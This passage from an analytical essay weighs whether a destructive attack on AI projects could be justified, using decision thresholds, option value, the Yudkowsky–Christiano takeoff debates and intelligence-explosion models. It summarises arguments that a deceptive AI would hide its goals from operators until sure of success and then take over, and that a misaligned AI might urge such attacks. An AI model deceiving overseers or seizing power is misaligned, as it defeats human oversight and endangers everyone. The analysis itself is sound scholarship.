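Setting C = 10 probably overstates the importance of the direct damage. If the catastrophe is the death of eight billion people and only deaths count, C = 10 means 800 million deaths. An attack that killed eight million people would be among the worst crimes in history, but C would be only 0.1, and the threshold against doing nothing would be 0.33%. A 5% chance that a mistaken attack causes a catastrophe would raise the threshold back to about 15%. An actor could therefore estimate the direct casualties carefully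 and still get the threshold wrong, because most of the expected harm comes from outcomes it did not plan.

Expected loss may also be the wrong thing to minimise. Someone who cares mostly about avoiding the worst outcomes might accept more false alarms. Stephenson simulated total losses over a month of daily forecasts and found that a false alarm rate of 8% gave the lowest average loss, while a rate of 23% gave the lowest risk of a very large total loss. But in that model the only loss from a false alarm is the cost of protection. If a false alarm can start a war, accepting more of them may make the worst outcomes more likely.

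### Turning a threshold into evidence

A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Multiplying the odds of the hypothesis by this ratio gives the updated odds. An actor who starts at 20% (odds of 1 to 4) needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 36 to reach 90% (odds of 9 to 1). A positive test result would be just strong enough if the test came out positive in 72% of the worlds where the model is true and 2% of the worlds where it is false.

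| Starting probability | Ratio needed for 33% | For 50% | For 90% | For 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5 | 19 | 171 | 361 |
| 20% | 2 | 4 | 36 | 76 |
| 50% | Already above | Already there | 9 | 19 |

No single observation has to be that strong. Two independent results with ratios of 6 would give a combined ratio of 36. But independent results are hard to get. If a company runs three tests of how much its AI speeds up research, and all three use the same model on similar tasks, a quirk of that model could produce all three results. Multiplying their ratios would count much of the same evidence three times.

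The likelihood ratio must also be for the whole world model, not just for a hard takeoff. Suppose a company sees its AI rapidly improving itself, and thinks the chance of seeing this would be 90% if the world model were true. The company might also see this if the model were false, because five companies were advancing together or because the resulting AI was easy to control. If the chance of seeing it when the model is false is 60%, the likelihood ratio is only 1.5, and the observation raises the company's probability that the model is true from 20% to 27%.

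Stephenson shows that as a hazard becomes rarer, the expected loss depends less on how often warnings catch it and more on how often they are false. An actor who thinks the world model is unlikely should therefore look for tests that rarely come out positive in ordinary worlds, even if those tests sometimes miss the danger.

### Astronomical stakes

In the original formula, the threshold C/(qL) shrinks as L grows. It is 33% when L is 100, 0.33% when L is 10,000, and about one in thirty million when L is a billion. Human extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, and they could vastly outnumber the people alive today. If L includes their lives, it seems that almost any suspicion of a catastrophic AI would justify almost any attack.

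*Big Bang, Low Bar* defends a more modest principle, that the bar for taking a risk seriously falls as the stakes rise. One of its examples is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. A small chance of killing the crew was reason enough to wait, so the engineers didn't have to show that disaster was likely. But NASA could have launched later, whereas destroying the world's AI hardware would be much harder to reverse, so the same reasoning doesn't automatically justify an attack.

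The paper also considers Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger promises a vast reward or threatens a vast harm to get someone's wallet. If the reward or harm is large enough, handing over the wallet looks worthwhile however little the victim believes the stranger. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". This is a fair reason to take AI risk seriously, but it doesn't show that an attack would help. The case for an attack could still depend on a very small chance of success.

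A more basic problem is that the argument supports opposite acts equally well. Suppose one company thinks there is a 1% chance that a rival's AI will end humanity, and the rival thinks there is a 1% chance that halting AI will leave humanity defenceless against some later danger. If the stakes are large enough, each has a reason to attack the other, and a third party who fears both attacks has a reason to strike first.

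*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) discusses a similar problem: nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. But there is no plausible way it could, and it seems just as likely that *not* dropping it would, so the expected losses balance out. They don't balance so neatly for an attack on AI projects, because people can describe plausible routes to catastrophe both from attacking and from not attacking. The actor has to estimate which is more likely, and the size of the stakes doesn't help with that.

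In the formula that includes h, C stops mattering as L grows, and the threshold against doing nothing approaches h/(q + h) rather than zero. If the attack has a 30% chance of averting a real catastrophe and a 10% chance of causing one when the world model is false, the actor needs at least 25% confidence in the model, however large the future might be. The threshold against the milder measure approaches 50%. Astronomical stakes lower these thresholds from 50% and 95%, respectively, because the attack's direct damage becomes negligible by comparison. But the thresholds fall almost to zero only if the actor is also almost certain that the attack cannot destroy the future or lock in a bad one.

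### Should tiny probabilities count?

One might try to avoid the problem by ignoring very small probabilities. Fanaticism, in philosophy, is the view that a tiny chance of a large enough good is better than a guaranteed modest good. Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2020) accepts that this view sounds absurd but argues that rejecting it is worse.

One of his arguments concerns trade-offs that look attractive one at a time. Most people would probably exchange the certainty of saving a million lives for a 99.9% chance of saving ten million. They would probably also accept the same trade again, each time losing a thousandth of the remaining probability and multiplying the lives saved by ten. After about 21,000 trades, the chance of saving anyone is one in a billion. To avoid this, a person must refuse one of the trades, which means that at some point no increase in the reward, however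 large, can make up for a tiny drop in probability.

Wilkinson also argues that people who reject fanaticism may have to let their choices depend on remote events they can't affect. Someone deciding between two risky policies today might first need to know how well life went in ancient Egypt. He defends this argument against recent objections in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

According to a *Summary* of *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Christian Tarsney thinks sceptics of fanaticism should prefer "permissivism", the view that a person's preferences can be incomplete and need be neither fanatical nor anti-fanatical. On this view, an actor could reasonably decline to stake everything on a tiny chance of an enormous good, even without a rule that forbids such gambles.

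None of these positions does much to justify the attack. Fanaticism requires the actor to count a tiny chance that the attack ruins the future as well as a tiny chance that it saves it. Ignoring small probabilities could be more dangerous, because an actor that disregards anything under 1% would disregard a 0.5% chance that its own plan kills everyone. If the important probabilities are around 10% or 30%, as many people who fear AI believe, the debate about fanaticism hardly affects the decision.

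### When the argument itself may be wrong

An actor may have an argument that takeoff will be hard and that the leader will rule the world. It may calculate from this argument that the world model has a 95% chance of being true. But that is the probability *if the argument is sound*. Ord and colleagues give the general formula, in which X is the event and A means that the argument is sound:

P(X) = P(X | A)P(A) + P(X | not A)P(not A).

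Suppose the argument has a 60% chance of being sound, and the actor would give the world model a 10% chance without it. The overall probability is 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.10 × 0.4, or 61%. This is well above the 33% threshold but far below 90%. To reach 90%, the actor would need to be 94% sure that the argument is sound.

Ord and colleagues focused mainly on the opposite case, in which a safety report gives a disaster very low odds. If a report puts the risk at one in a billion, but its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the real risk depends mostly on what happens if it is flawed. If the chance of disaster would then be one in a thousand, the real risk is about one in a million. They point out that the same reasoning lowers extremely high estimates. The correction is negligible when the estimate is moderate and the argument is very reliable, but not when the argument has a 40%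 chance of being flawed.

A 40% chance that an argument about takeoff is flawed may not be too pessimistic. Ord and colleagues describe an influential safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory that needed around thirty steps. If an argument about takeoff has thirty steps, and each has a 1.7% chance of being wrong, the whole argument has about a 40% chance of being flawed. The collider analysis used well-tested physics, and it still had a flaw that nobody noticed until the machine had been running for five years.

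They divide the possible mistakes into errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin made an error of theory when he estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it from inside. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb released 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 to an error of calculation, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Researchers forecasting a takeoff could likewise be wrong about what intelligence can do, leave out a bottleneck such as experiments that take months, or make a mistake in a spreadsheet.

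The possibility of error also weakens new evidence. The test described earlier is positive in 72% of worlds where the model is true and 2% of worlds where it is false, a likelihood ratio of 36. If there is a 10% chance that the test measures the wrong thing, and would then come out positive half the time whether or not the model is true, the ratio drops to about 10. A positive result then raises the actor's probability that the model is true from 20% to 72%, rather than to 90%.

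Ord and colleagues recommend independent arguments as a remedy. If each argument has a 60% chance of being sound, and any sound one would justify 95% confidence in the conclusion, two arguments bring the overall probability to 81% and three bring it to just under 90%. But arguments for a hard takeoff often share assumptions about how AI does research, so three papers may not provide three independent arguments.

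The possibility of error can also favour action. Someone who gives the world model only a 2% chance of being right should ask what they would believe if their own reasoning were flawed, and might raise their estimate. Doubt about an argument moves extreme estimates towards what one would believe without it, which weakens the case for a plan that needs 90% confidence more than the case for a small precaution that needs 5%.

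### Corrupted reasoning

These calculations treat mistakes as accidents, but an actor deciding whether to take over the world's AI industry also has a motive to misjudge the decision. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), Yudkowsky suggests that humans may have evolved to start revolutions in the sincere belief that they are morally better than the current rulers, and then to be corrupted by power. They don't plan to be corrupted, but this pattern of behavior helped their ancestors reproduce. He describes such people as running on "corrupted hardware". If he is right, an actor's belief that seizing power would be good for everyone is not much evidence that it would be.

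A project's conviction that an attack is right could be weak evidence that it is. Suppose one leading AI project in a hundred is in a position where an attack really would be right, and that it always recognises this. If five of the other 99 wrongly convince themselves that they are too, then a convinced project has only a one in six chance of being right, even though the members of all six might feel equally certain.

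Yudkowsky's solution is a rule against cheating to seize power for the good of the tribe, even when doing so *would* benefit the tribe. He deliberately wrote "would" because, if the rule covered only cases where seizing power "seems" beneficial, people would reply that in their case it really is. He still regards this as consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best results. People can't trust their judgement about when to break the rule, so they get better results by following it.

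He calls a rule of this kind an ethical injunction and illustrates it with an unfinished AI that concludes it should deceive its programmers. That conclusion is a sign that something has gone wrong with the AI's goals, so it should shut down without reconsidering. If it reconsidered, it would be using the same faulty goals to judge whether to shut down. Similarly, a company that decides to attack its rivals might treat the decision as a sign that its deliberations have failed. An internal review would help only if the reviewers did not share the company's motives.

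Yudkowsky limits this rule to humans. He thinks power corrupts people because of a biological adaptation that a well-designed AI would not have, and he would not be alarmed if such an AI sacrificed one person to save five. His exemption applies to an AI that makes well-calibrated estimates, so a company that left the decision to its AI would need to know that it had one. As Carlsmith argued, power is useful for nearly any aim, so an AI with the wrong goals could recommend the attack as confidently as one with the right goals. Relying on the AI could therefore add a second source of bias to the company's own.

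In *Galaxy brain resistance* (2025), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin offers a way to test the argument instead of the person, by asking how hard it is to misuse a style of reasoning to justify whatever one already wanted to do. He compares this to falsifiability in science, because arguments that can justify anything imply nothing. The argument from astronomical stakes does badly on this test, since it can support attacking AI projects, defending them, or attacking the attackers. An argument does better if it specifies in advance how fast AI must improve and how far ahead the leader must be, because a measurement could then refute it.

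Buterin recommends holding firm principles that can override a clever argument, and avoiding incentives that distort one's thinking. He advises people who want to work on AI safety not to join a company that is speeding up fully autonomous frontier AI. This advice is a problem for the idea of a pivotal act, because the group best able to carry one out would probably be such a company, and it would have more to gain than anyone else from believing the world model.

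### Can a prohibition survive the threat of extinction?

If an actor can't trust its own calculations, perhaps it should never attack, whatever it believes. In *What Deontological Bars?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander gives two reasons for rules like this, using the example of assassinating elected leaders. First, the would-be assassin is probably wrong about the consequences. Second, even a brilliant forecaster should hold back, because many more people think they are brilliant forecasters than are. If everyone acted on their own forecast, every leader would face constant attempts, so the only stable rule is one that applies to everyone.

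The second reason applies well to AI companies. If destroying a rival's hardware became acceptable whenever a company was worried enough, every leading company would have to prepare for attack, and some would strike first. Companies would also hide their progress, making any agreement to slow down harder to verify.

Alexander has trouble stating the rule exactly. "Act as if everyone would do the same" would forbid Ukraine from having an army, since the world would be better if no country had one. His best attempt forbids acts that would be bad if everyone did them, unless the norm against them has already broken down so far that anyone who follows it will lose to someone who doesn't. AI companies do not bomb each other, so this rule forbids the first attack. But a company could claim that a reckless competitor had broken a more important norm, against endangering everyone. Alexander recognises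 this weakness, and notes that some people will always look for signs that a norm no longer applies.

*Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs* (2026), a reply to Alexander, argues that whether someone has broken such a rule should depend on what they believed and intended, just as breaking a glass by accident differs from smashing it on purpose. This is a reasonable way to assign blame, but a commenter objects that rules exist to override people's conclusions, so a rule must apply even when someone believes it gives the wrong answer. If a ban on attacking AI projects exempted everyone who sincerely expected extinction, it would restrain only people who had no reason to attack.

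The difficult case is an actor that is right about the danger but follows the rule, because everyone then dies, including the people the rule was supposed to protect. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether he can endorse injunctions that hold in every possible state of belief. He discusses a wartime test case in which Norwegian saboteurs sank a civilian ferry, the *Hydro*, to stop a shipment of heavy water for Germany's nuclear programme, killing eighteen people. He thinks Germany very likely wouldn't have built a bomb anyway, but he can't bring himself to criticise the decision.

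A defender of the prohibition can accept that a justified attack is possible and still deny that anyone could identify one reliably enough. On the earlier numbers, with a 10% chance that a mistaken attack causes a catastrophe, letting groups attack whenever they felt sure they should would beat always doing nothing only if more than half of them were right about the world model. It would beat the milder measure only if more than nineteen in twenty were right. A group can't infer this success rate from its own feeling of certainty, and it has no past cases to consult because no group has ever been in this position.

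This defence is strong for a secret attack by one company, because almost everything that could corrupt the company's judgement is present and nobody outside can check that judgement. It is weaker when many parties have agreed to use force and announced it beforehand. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky proposes a treaty that would put the specialised chips used for large AI systems under international supervision. If a country built an unmonitored data centre and diplomacy failed, the treaty powers would destroy the data centre with conventional weapons. He distinguishes this from a private attack because everyone would know the rule in advance and could avoid the violence by obeying it.

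A commenter accepts that predictable force is better than chaotic force but disputes that it always comes from states. The commenter argues that when the English Parliament fought Charles I, its claim to legitimacy came from following norms that the king was violating. Governments can also act secretly and capriciously. So a prohibition that exempted every government would be too weak, since a state that secretly destroyed foreign AI projects based on its own forecast would have the same reasons to distrust itself as a company would. A better exemption would require the attacker to state its rule publicly, show others the evidence and give the target a realistic chance to comply. A destructive pivotal act that depends on surprise could not meet those conditions.

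## Whether better evidence could arrive in time

An actor that doubts its world model can wait, learn more and decide later whether to attack. Economists who have studied this kind of choice since the 1970s found that when an act is irreversible, waiting has a value of its own, provided that the actor will learn something before it loses the chance to act. People who write about AI risk disagree about whether anyone will learn enough about takeoff in time.

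### What waiting is worth

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a paper from the same year, studied decisions such as whether to build on wild land that can't be restored later. Somebody who waits can still build once the benefits are clearer, and option value is what they gain by keeping that choice open. The OECD points out that option value requires an opportunity to gather new information, as well as uncertainty and irreversibility.

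Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a simple version with two periods. Landowners can build in the first period, or wait and learn the true benefits at the start of the second. If they expect to learn nothing, they can only compare the average result of building with the average result of preserving. If they expect to learn the truth, they can pick the better option in each case. The difference is

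option value = E[max(build, preserve)] − max(E[build], E[preserve]),

where E stands for the expected value. It can't be negative, because free information never makes a decision worse, and it doesn't depend on disliking risk. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, left it out by replacing uncertain benefits with their average.

A destructive pivotal act is like building on the land, because the actor can attack later but can't undo an attack. Suppose, as before, that the catastrophe's harm is 100, the attack's harm is 10, and the attack has a 30% chance of averting the catastrophe if the actor's world model is true. If the actor thinks the model has a 50% chance of being true, attacking now is worth 0.5 × 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 5 more than never attacking.

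Now suppose a test will show conclusively whether the model is true. If it is, the actor attacks and gains 30 − 10 = 20. If it isn't, the actor does nothing and gains 0. Waiting is therefore worth 10 on average, and the option value is 5.

The actor may lose its chance to act while it waits, for instance if a rival's AI takes over first. If the risk of this is 20%, waiting is worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 20 = 8, which is still better than 5. The two are equal when the risk is 50%. If the test teaches the actor nothing, waiting has no benefit and still risks losing the chance. Most real tests would be partly informative.

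| What the test shows | Value of waiting if there is no risk | Value with a 20% risk of losing the chance | Risk at which attacking now is equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusive | 10 | 8 | 50% |
| Positive in 90% of worlds where the model is true and 30% where it is false | 7.5 | 6 | 33% |
| Positive in 90% of worlds where it is true and 60% where it is false | 6 | 4.8 | 17% |
| Nothing | 5 | 4 | 0% |

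The prospect of a test also raises the threshold probability. If r is the risk of losing the chance, attacking now beats waiting for a conclusive test only when

p > C/(rqL + (1 − r)C).

With a 20% risk, the threshold is 71%, compared with 33% when no test is coming.

The table uses the same risk whether or not the model is true, but the risk probably differs, because the actor might have years to decide in a gradual takeoff and only weeks in a hard one. Suppose the risk is 10% if the model is false and 60% if it is true. The actor will want to attack only if the model is true, so the relevant risk is 60%, not the 35% average. Waiting is then worth only 4, and attacking now is better, whereas a 35% risk would favor waiting for a conclusive test.

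This is the best argument for acting early, but it leaves out the harm that a mistaken attack could cause. If attacking when the model is false has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the value of attacking immediately falls from 5 to zero. A conclusive test would prevent that mistake, so waiting would still be worth 4.

If tests can't provide useful evidence, that is a reason to attack sooner only for an actor that is already confident enough to attack. An actor that gives the model a 20% chance of being right would expect to lose 4 by attacking now, and if it can never learn more, it should never attack.

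### Why the evidence might come too late

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) is a transcript in which Yudkowsky responds to Christiano's essay *Takeoff Speeds* and argues that there may be very little warning. He expects world output to stay on its usual trend until the world abruptly ends. He accepts that the decisive AI will have predecessors, but thinks they may come only slightly earlier. He compares this to the first nuclear pile to sustain a chain reaction, since a pile that was almost good enough had existed an hour before. He suggests that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself might similarly appear only a month, or possibly an hour, before one that is great at it.

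In his analogy, each generation of neutrons in a pile is some multiple of the last. If the multiple is 0.999, about a third of the original number remains after 1,000 generations. If it is 1.001, the number nearly triples over the same period and grows about 22,000-fold after 10,000 generations. AI could have a similar threshold. Progress would fizzle out if each improvement led to slightly less than one further improvement of the same size, and would take off if it led to slightly more.

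But a sharp threshold doesn't by itself make useful tests impossible, because someone could measure the multiple before it reached 1. In a pile with a steady outside source of neutrons, activity is proportional to 1/(1 − k), where k is the multiple, so it is ten times higher at 0.99 than at 0.9. People who tracked the multiple could therefore see the threshold coming, which they couldn't do by watching only for an explosion.

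An AI that misled its developers would be harder to measure. Yudkowsky argues that an AI able to hide 95% of what it was doing would avoid suspicious behaviour, because its operators might catch it, but would act once it was certain of hiding everything. The operators would see no small, failed attempts beforehand. They might even see the AI start to avoid things they disapproved of and take this as a good sign, when it had only begun to understand what they would punish.

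People also haven't all agreed on which observation should count as an alarm. Yudkowsky predicts that, however fast takeoff is, people will be able to look back and name earlier systems that foreshadowed it, but that won't help anyone who has to recognise the sign beforehand. He also doubts that governments would respond to a warning sign. In Ngo and Yudkowsky, a 2021 conversation, he tells the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo that any particular government will probably prepare for AGI no better than governments prepared for the 2007 mortgage crisis. Ngo points out that many countries imposed unprecedentedly severe lockdowns during the Covid pandemic, and Yudkowsky admits that he hadn't expected them. But the lockdowns began after people had started dying, and a hard takeoff might not allow governments to respond that late.

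Good behaviour from today's systems may not be much evidence either. In Yudkowsky's *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology* (2024), a salesman for a fraudulent investment scheme boasts that everyone who withdrew money after two years received 144% of what they put in. He dismisses doubts about the next investors as mere theory. But until the money ran out, a fraudster who pays early investors with later investors' money would have the same record as an honest fund manager.

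Yudkowsky applies this to AI with five deliberately oversimplified stages. In the first, systems aren't smart enough to consider wiping out humanity. In the second, they sometimes talk about it, and their developers train them to stop. Systems in the third stage have more coherent goals, and those in the fourth are clever enough to hide their goals. In the fifth, an AI calculates that it will win and kills everyone. Systems in the fourth stage would look as well behaved as those in the first, and nobody would survive the fifth to learn from the mistake, so the most informative evidence about takeoff may come too late to use.

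The dialogue also answers the complaint that such a theory is unfalsifiable because it gives no date for the disaster. The theory that a coin is fair is usually true, even though the next toss can't refute it as it may refute the theory that the coin always lands heads. This is a good answer, but people believe that coins are fair because they have tossed many of them, and nobody has watched a takeoff. If safe and dangerous AI would behave identically today, then good behaviour has a likelihood ratio of 1, and an actor that started at 20% should stay there. Yudkowsky's argument shows that the actor shouldn't become less worried, but it gives no reason to become more confident in the world model.

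### Ngo's request for predictions

Ngo asked why Yudkowsky was so confident if the decisive evidence would arrive so late. Much of Yudkowsky's case for danger rests on the idea that any sufficiently capable mind will choose actions by their expected outcomes, which economists formalise as expected utility theory. Ngo argued that people easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits data they have already seen. He thought the only reliable protection was to make predictions that could turn out false, and he asked which successful predictions the theory had made.

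Yudkowsky answered that most of the theory's predictions are so ordinary that people don't give it credit for them. For example, if a regulation stops someone from making money in one way, they will look for another. Ngo objected that almost any theory fits observations like that. Yudkowsky also predicted that training a large AI system until it solves many novel problems will tend to produce something that weighs possible outcomes and divides its resources between plans accordingly. He said that he would love to have a theory with detailed, confirmed predictions, but that people have only two major examples of general optimisation to learn from, natural selection and human beings, and have to reason as well as they can from those.

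He compared himself to someone lost in a forest who tries to work out which way is north and sets off, without the confidence that a map would give. That is a sensible way to live with uncertainty when a wrong guess can be reversed, as a walker's usually can. But a group that destroyed the world's AI hardware could not undo it, and if the threshold is 71% or 90%, the group would need evidence that gives it confidence closer to what a map provides.

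In another conversation in the series, Ngo and Yudkowsky tried to find a test on which they would disagree. Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky had made any predictions between 2008 and 2015 about what AI would be able to do before AGI. Yudkowsky couldn't think of any in particular and said he couldn't normally predict such things from his model of the future. He did count the abilities of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as some evidence for a rival view that he associated with Dario Amodei and considered close to Christiano's. Unlike Yudkowsky, Amodei had made something like an advance prediction.

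Ngo then imagined a later model that could defend a reasonable position in a debate with an economics professor. Yudkowsky thought a model might manage this by rearranging arguments it had read, without being able to do science. His view also allowed for AI systems writing papers that passed peer review, because he doesn't think much of peer review. Ngo said this made it harder to find a test on which their predictions differed.

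Yudkowsky came closest to a risky prediction when he guessed that models trained by gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, would be worse at science than a "village idiot" if they had little general intelligence. Ngo called this a strong prediction. But nobody had defined "little", so if such a model did good science, Yudkowsky could conclude that it had been generally intelligent after all.

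### What Yudkowsky missed

Yudkowsky also told Ngo about a mistake he had made when he debated the speed of AI progress with the economist Robin Hanson in 2008. Hanson thought that AI would improve slowly, and Yudkowsky's strongest reply was that an AI could improve itself. He concentrated on that possibility and overlooked a more boring one, that developers could make rapid progress by using far more computing power. As he put it, "Throwing 10,000 TPUs at something and actually getting progress" was not a famous idea at the time. (TPUs are Google's chips for machine learning.)

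He doesn't think this refutes his claim about self-improvement, which was that an AI could go much further by improving itself once it was capable enough, not that self-improvement would get AI to human level. He still expects a sufficiently smart AI to improve itself in this way if people lose control of it. He also thinks that AI turned out even less like Hanson's picture than he had predicted, so his mistake isn't simply evidence for gradual takeoff.

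Ngo drew a different lesson, that a correct argument about self-improvement supports a forecast only if one assumes that nothing else will happen first and make the argument less relevant. He argued that anyone told in 2008 that a surprising revolution in AI was coming should have become less confident that self-improvement was the key to the subject, even without knowing what the revolution was. Yudkowsky granted that the argument needed this assumption and said people should learn to state it openly. He also thought another surprising revolution before AGI was quite possible, but warned against counting on one that would bring particular benefits.

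An actor could be right that AI will eventually improve itself very fast and still be wrong about the years before it does. Before then, somebody might find an inexpensive way to align AI, or governments might agree on a halt. Yudkowsky's experience suggests that even someone who has thought about AI for decades can miss the most important development.

### The four-year doubling

Christiano's gradual view gives more definite signs to look for. He thinks it is usually easier to build a worse version of a technology first, and that a somewhat worse AGI would have almost as much impact as a better one. So he expects very powerful AI to transform the economy before incredibly powerful AI exists. He defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a full four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a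 year. He also expects output to double in eight years, at about 9% a year, before it doubles in two. The world economy now grows at around 3% a year, so either change would be easy to notice.

Christiano considers nuclear weapons the biggest exception to this pattern. Yudkowsky lists many more. He points out that no cryptocurrency had 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and 10% of its transactions a year before Bitcoin appeared, and that chimpanzees have brains very like ours but haven't got 10% of the way to the Moon. Christiano thinks the chimpanzee comparison is weak because evolution wasn't trying to produce animals that could do science, whereas AI developers are trying to make useful systems at every stage. Yudkowsky replies that, whatever evolution was selecting for, humans show that a small change to a mind can hugely change what it can do.

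He also doubts that even impressive pre-AGI systems could move the economy so much. He says researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, and bureaucracy causes the rest of the delay. He also argues that laws that stop people from building houses would stop AI from building them too. Christiano's essay describes the fast view as a jump from 3% growth a year to 3,000%, with no period of 30% growth in between. Yudkowsky objects that he expects growth to stay at about 5% until everybody suddenly dies, without ever reaching 3,000%.

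Under this criterion, a four-year doubling of output would be strong evidence for a gradual takeoff, and it would arrive while people could still change their plans. Its absence would at first be only weak evidence against one, since both sides expect ordinary growth in the early years. By the time output doubled in one year without the slower doubling, a hard takeoff would already be under way, so an actor waiting for this test to confirm its belief in a hard takeoff would probably wait too long.

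It could also draw the wrong conclusion from a failed test. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI could develop gradually and barely affect total output until it was close to transforming everything. Suppose AI accounts for 1% of the economy and grows fivefold every year, while the rest grows by 3%. Total output rises by 7% in the first year, 22% in the second and 79% in the third. The first one-year doubling begins a little over two years in, and output has grown by only about half in the four years before it. Christiano's criterion would classify this as fast, but anyone watching the AI industry would have had years of warning.

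Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed a bet on economic growth but struggled to design one that could pay out. Yudkowsky would win only when the world was too near its end for four more years of ordinary progress, so he would have little time to use the money. They found a clearer disagreement over how soon AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

### The Olympiad forecasts

At the International Mathematical Olympiad, the best school-age mathematicians in each country attempt six very hard problems. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano wrote that a gold would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, and that a silver or bronze would not change his mind at all.

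Google's systems reached the silver standard in 2024, scoring 28 out of 42 points after experts had translated the problems into formal languages and the computers had run for two or three days. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that a Gemini model reached gold the next year with 35 points, working in ordinary language within the 4.5-hour limit. The Olympiad's coordinators graded its answers. OpenAI's model also reached gold, and Reuters' *Google clinches milestone gold at global math competition* (2025) noted that no AI had done so before. Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won their bet.

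The result was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's forecast as on Christiano's, so the likelihood ratio was 2. Had no AI won gold, the ratio would have been about 1.1 in Christiano's favour. A ratio of 2 would raise an actor's credence from 20% to 33%, and getting from 20% to 90% would take more than five independent results of that strength. Both men had thought gold unlikely. One commenter had put it at 30%, and another believed that most people working in deep learning would put it above 16%.

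Even a ratio of 2 is too high if the question is takeoff speed rather than who made the better forecast. Neither man had thought about the Olympiad for long. Christiano called his forecast an intuition about a field he had never worked in, and said the bet had little to do with deep facts about intelligence or with whether progress is continuous in areas with heavy investment. He wrote that many other questions did bear on those matters, but that he and Yudkowsky hadn't found one they disagreed on. When the bet was settled, a commenter admitted to having lost track of which underlying beliefs had produced the disagreement.

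The best announced scores look surprisingly gradual, rising from 28 to 35 to 42, or seven points a year. The 42 comes from July 2026, when the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced that their models had scored full marks, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Three results on different problems, from different systems under different conditions, can't establish a trend, and no score can exceed 42. But someone who expected smooth, fast progress could also have predicted the result that won Yudkowsky his bet. AI beat Christiano's forecast without the kind of sudden jump that would distinguish a hard takeoff from a gradual one.

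### What would count as a test

In his Olympiad forecasts, Christiano wrote down beforehand what he would conclude from each result, and an actor considering an attack should do the same. Because he had done this, nobody could reasonably claim Google's silver as a victory for Yudkowsky. A company that already wanted to attack its rivals would be tempted to treat any impressive result as proof of a hard takeoff, and any unimpressive one as a sign that the takeoff was still to come. If it had to say in advance which results would lower its confidence, it would at least notice when it was counting every result as support.

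The result must also be much more likely if the world model is true than if it is false. Suppose a company decides to believe in a hard takeoff if its AI makes a major scientific discovery. People who expect a gradual takeoff also expect AI to make major discoveries, so the company would learn very little from one. It would do better to ask people who disagree with it how likely they think the result is. Christiano and Yudkowsky discovered how hard it is to find a good test only when they tried to agree on odds.

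When a test arrives can matter more than how reliable it is. In the two-period example, waiting for a conclusive test is worth 4 if the actor has a 60% chance of losing its opportunity in the meantime. A much less reliable test is positive in 90% of the worlds where the model is true and 30% of those where it is false. Waiting for that test is worth 6.75 if it comes early enough that the risk is only 10%. The actor should therefore look for early signs of how takeoff works, even ambiguous ones, rather than wait for conclusive evidence.

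Yudkowsky's neutron analogy suggests looking at how much further improvement each AI improvement brings about. AI can improve itself explosively only if that amount is enough to keep the process going. AI companies can estimate how close they are to that threshold before they reach it, and by 2026 some were already measuring how much AI sped up their own work. People who disagree about takeoff could state in advance what they expect those measurements to show.

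## Testing for hard takeoff: models of AI improving AI

Economists have modeled AI research to work out when each improvement in AI makes the next one come sooner. This depends on quantities that people can start to estimate before AI does all of its own research, so an actor could use these models to test premise 2, that takeoff will be hard.

The feedback loop starts when a company uses its AI for AI research. The AI might find a better way to train models or a way to run them with less compute. Once the company adopts it, the same chips can do more research, which leads to further improvements. But researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first, so each improvement takes more work than the last. Progress accelerates only if AI's capacity for research grows faster than the work required.

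AI could also design better chips, but making them takes years. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that a company can use improved software in its research almost immediately. Most of the models therefore describe a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress sustains its own acceleration while the stock of computer chips and human researchers stays fixed.

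### The returns condition

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, explains when such an explosion would happen. It starts with a toy model in which AI does all the research and progress is measured in papers. One AI writes one paper a month. After two papers, AI becomes twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AIs, which write two papers a month. How long the next doubling takes depends on how many papers it requires.

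| Doubling of efficiency | AIs at work | Fading loop: papers needed | Time taken | Accelerating loop: papers needed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |

Ideas get harder to find in both loops. In the fading loop, each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, so a workforce that has only doubled needs longer to finish it. In the accelerating loop, each doubling takes one and a half times as many. The times in the last column add up to eight months, so the toy model implies infinite progress by then. Nobody expects that, so the model must stop being accurate sooner.

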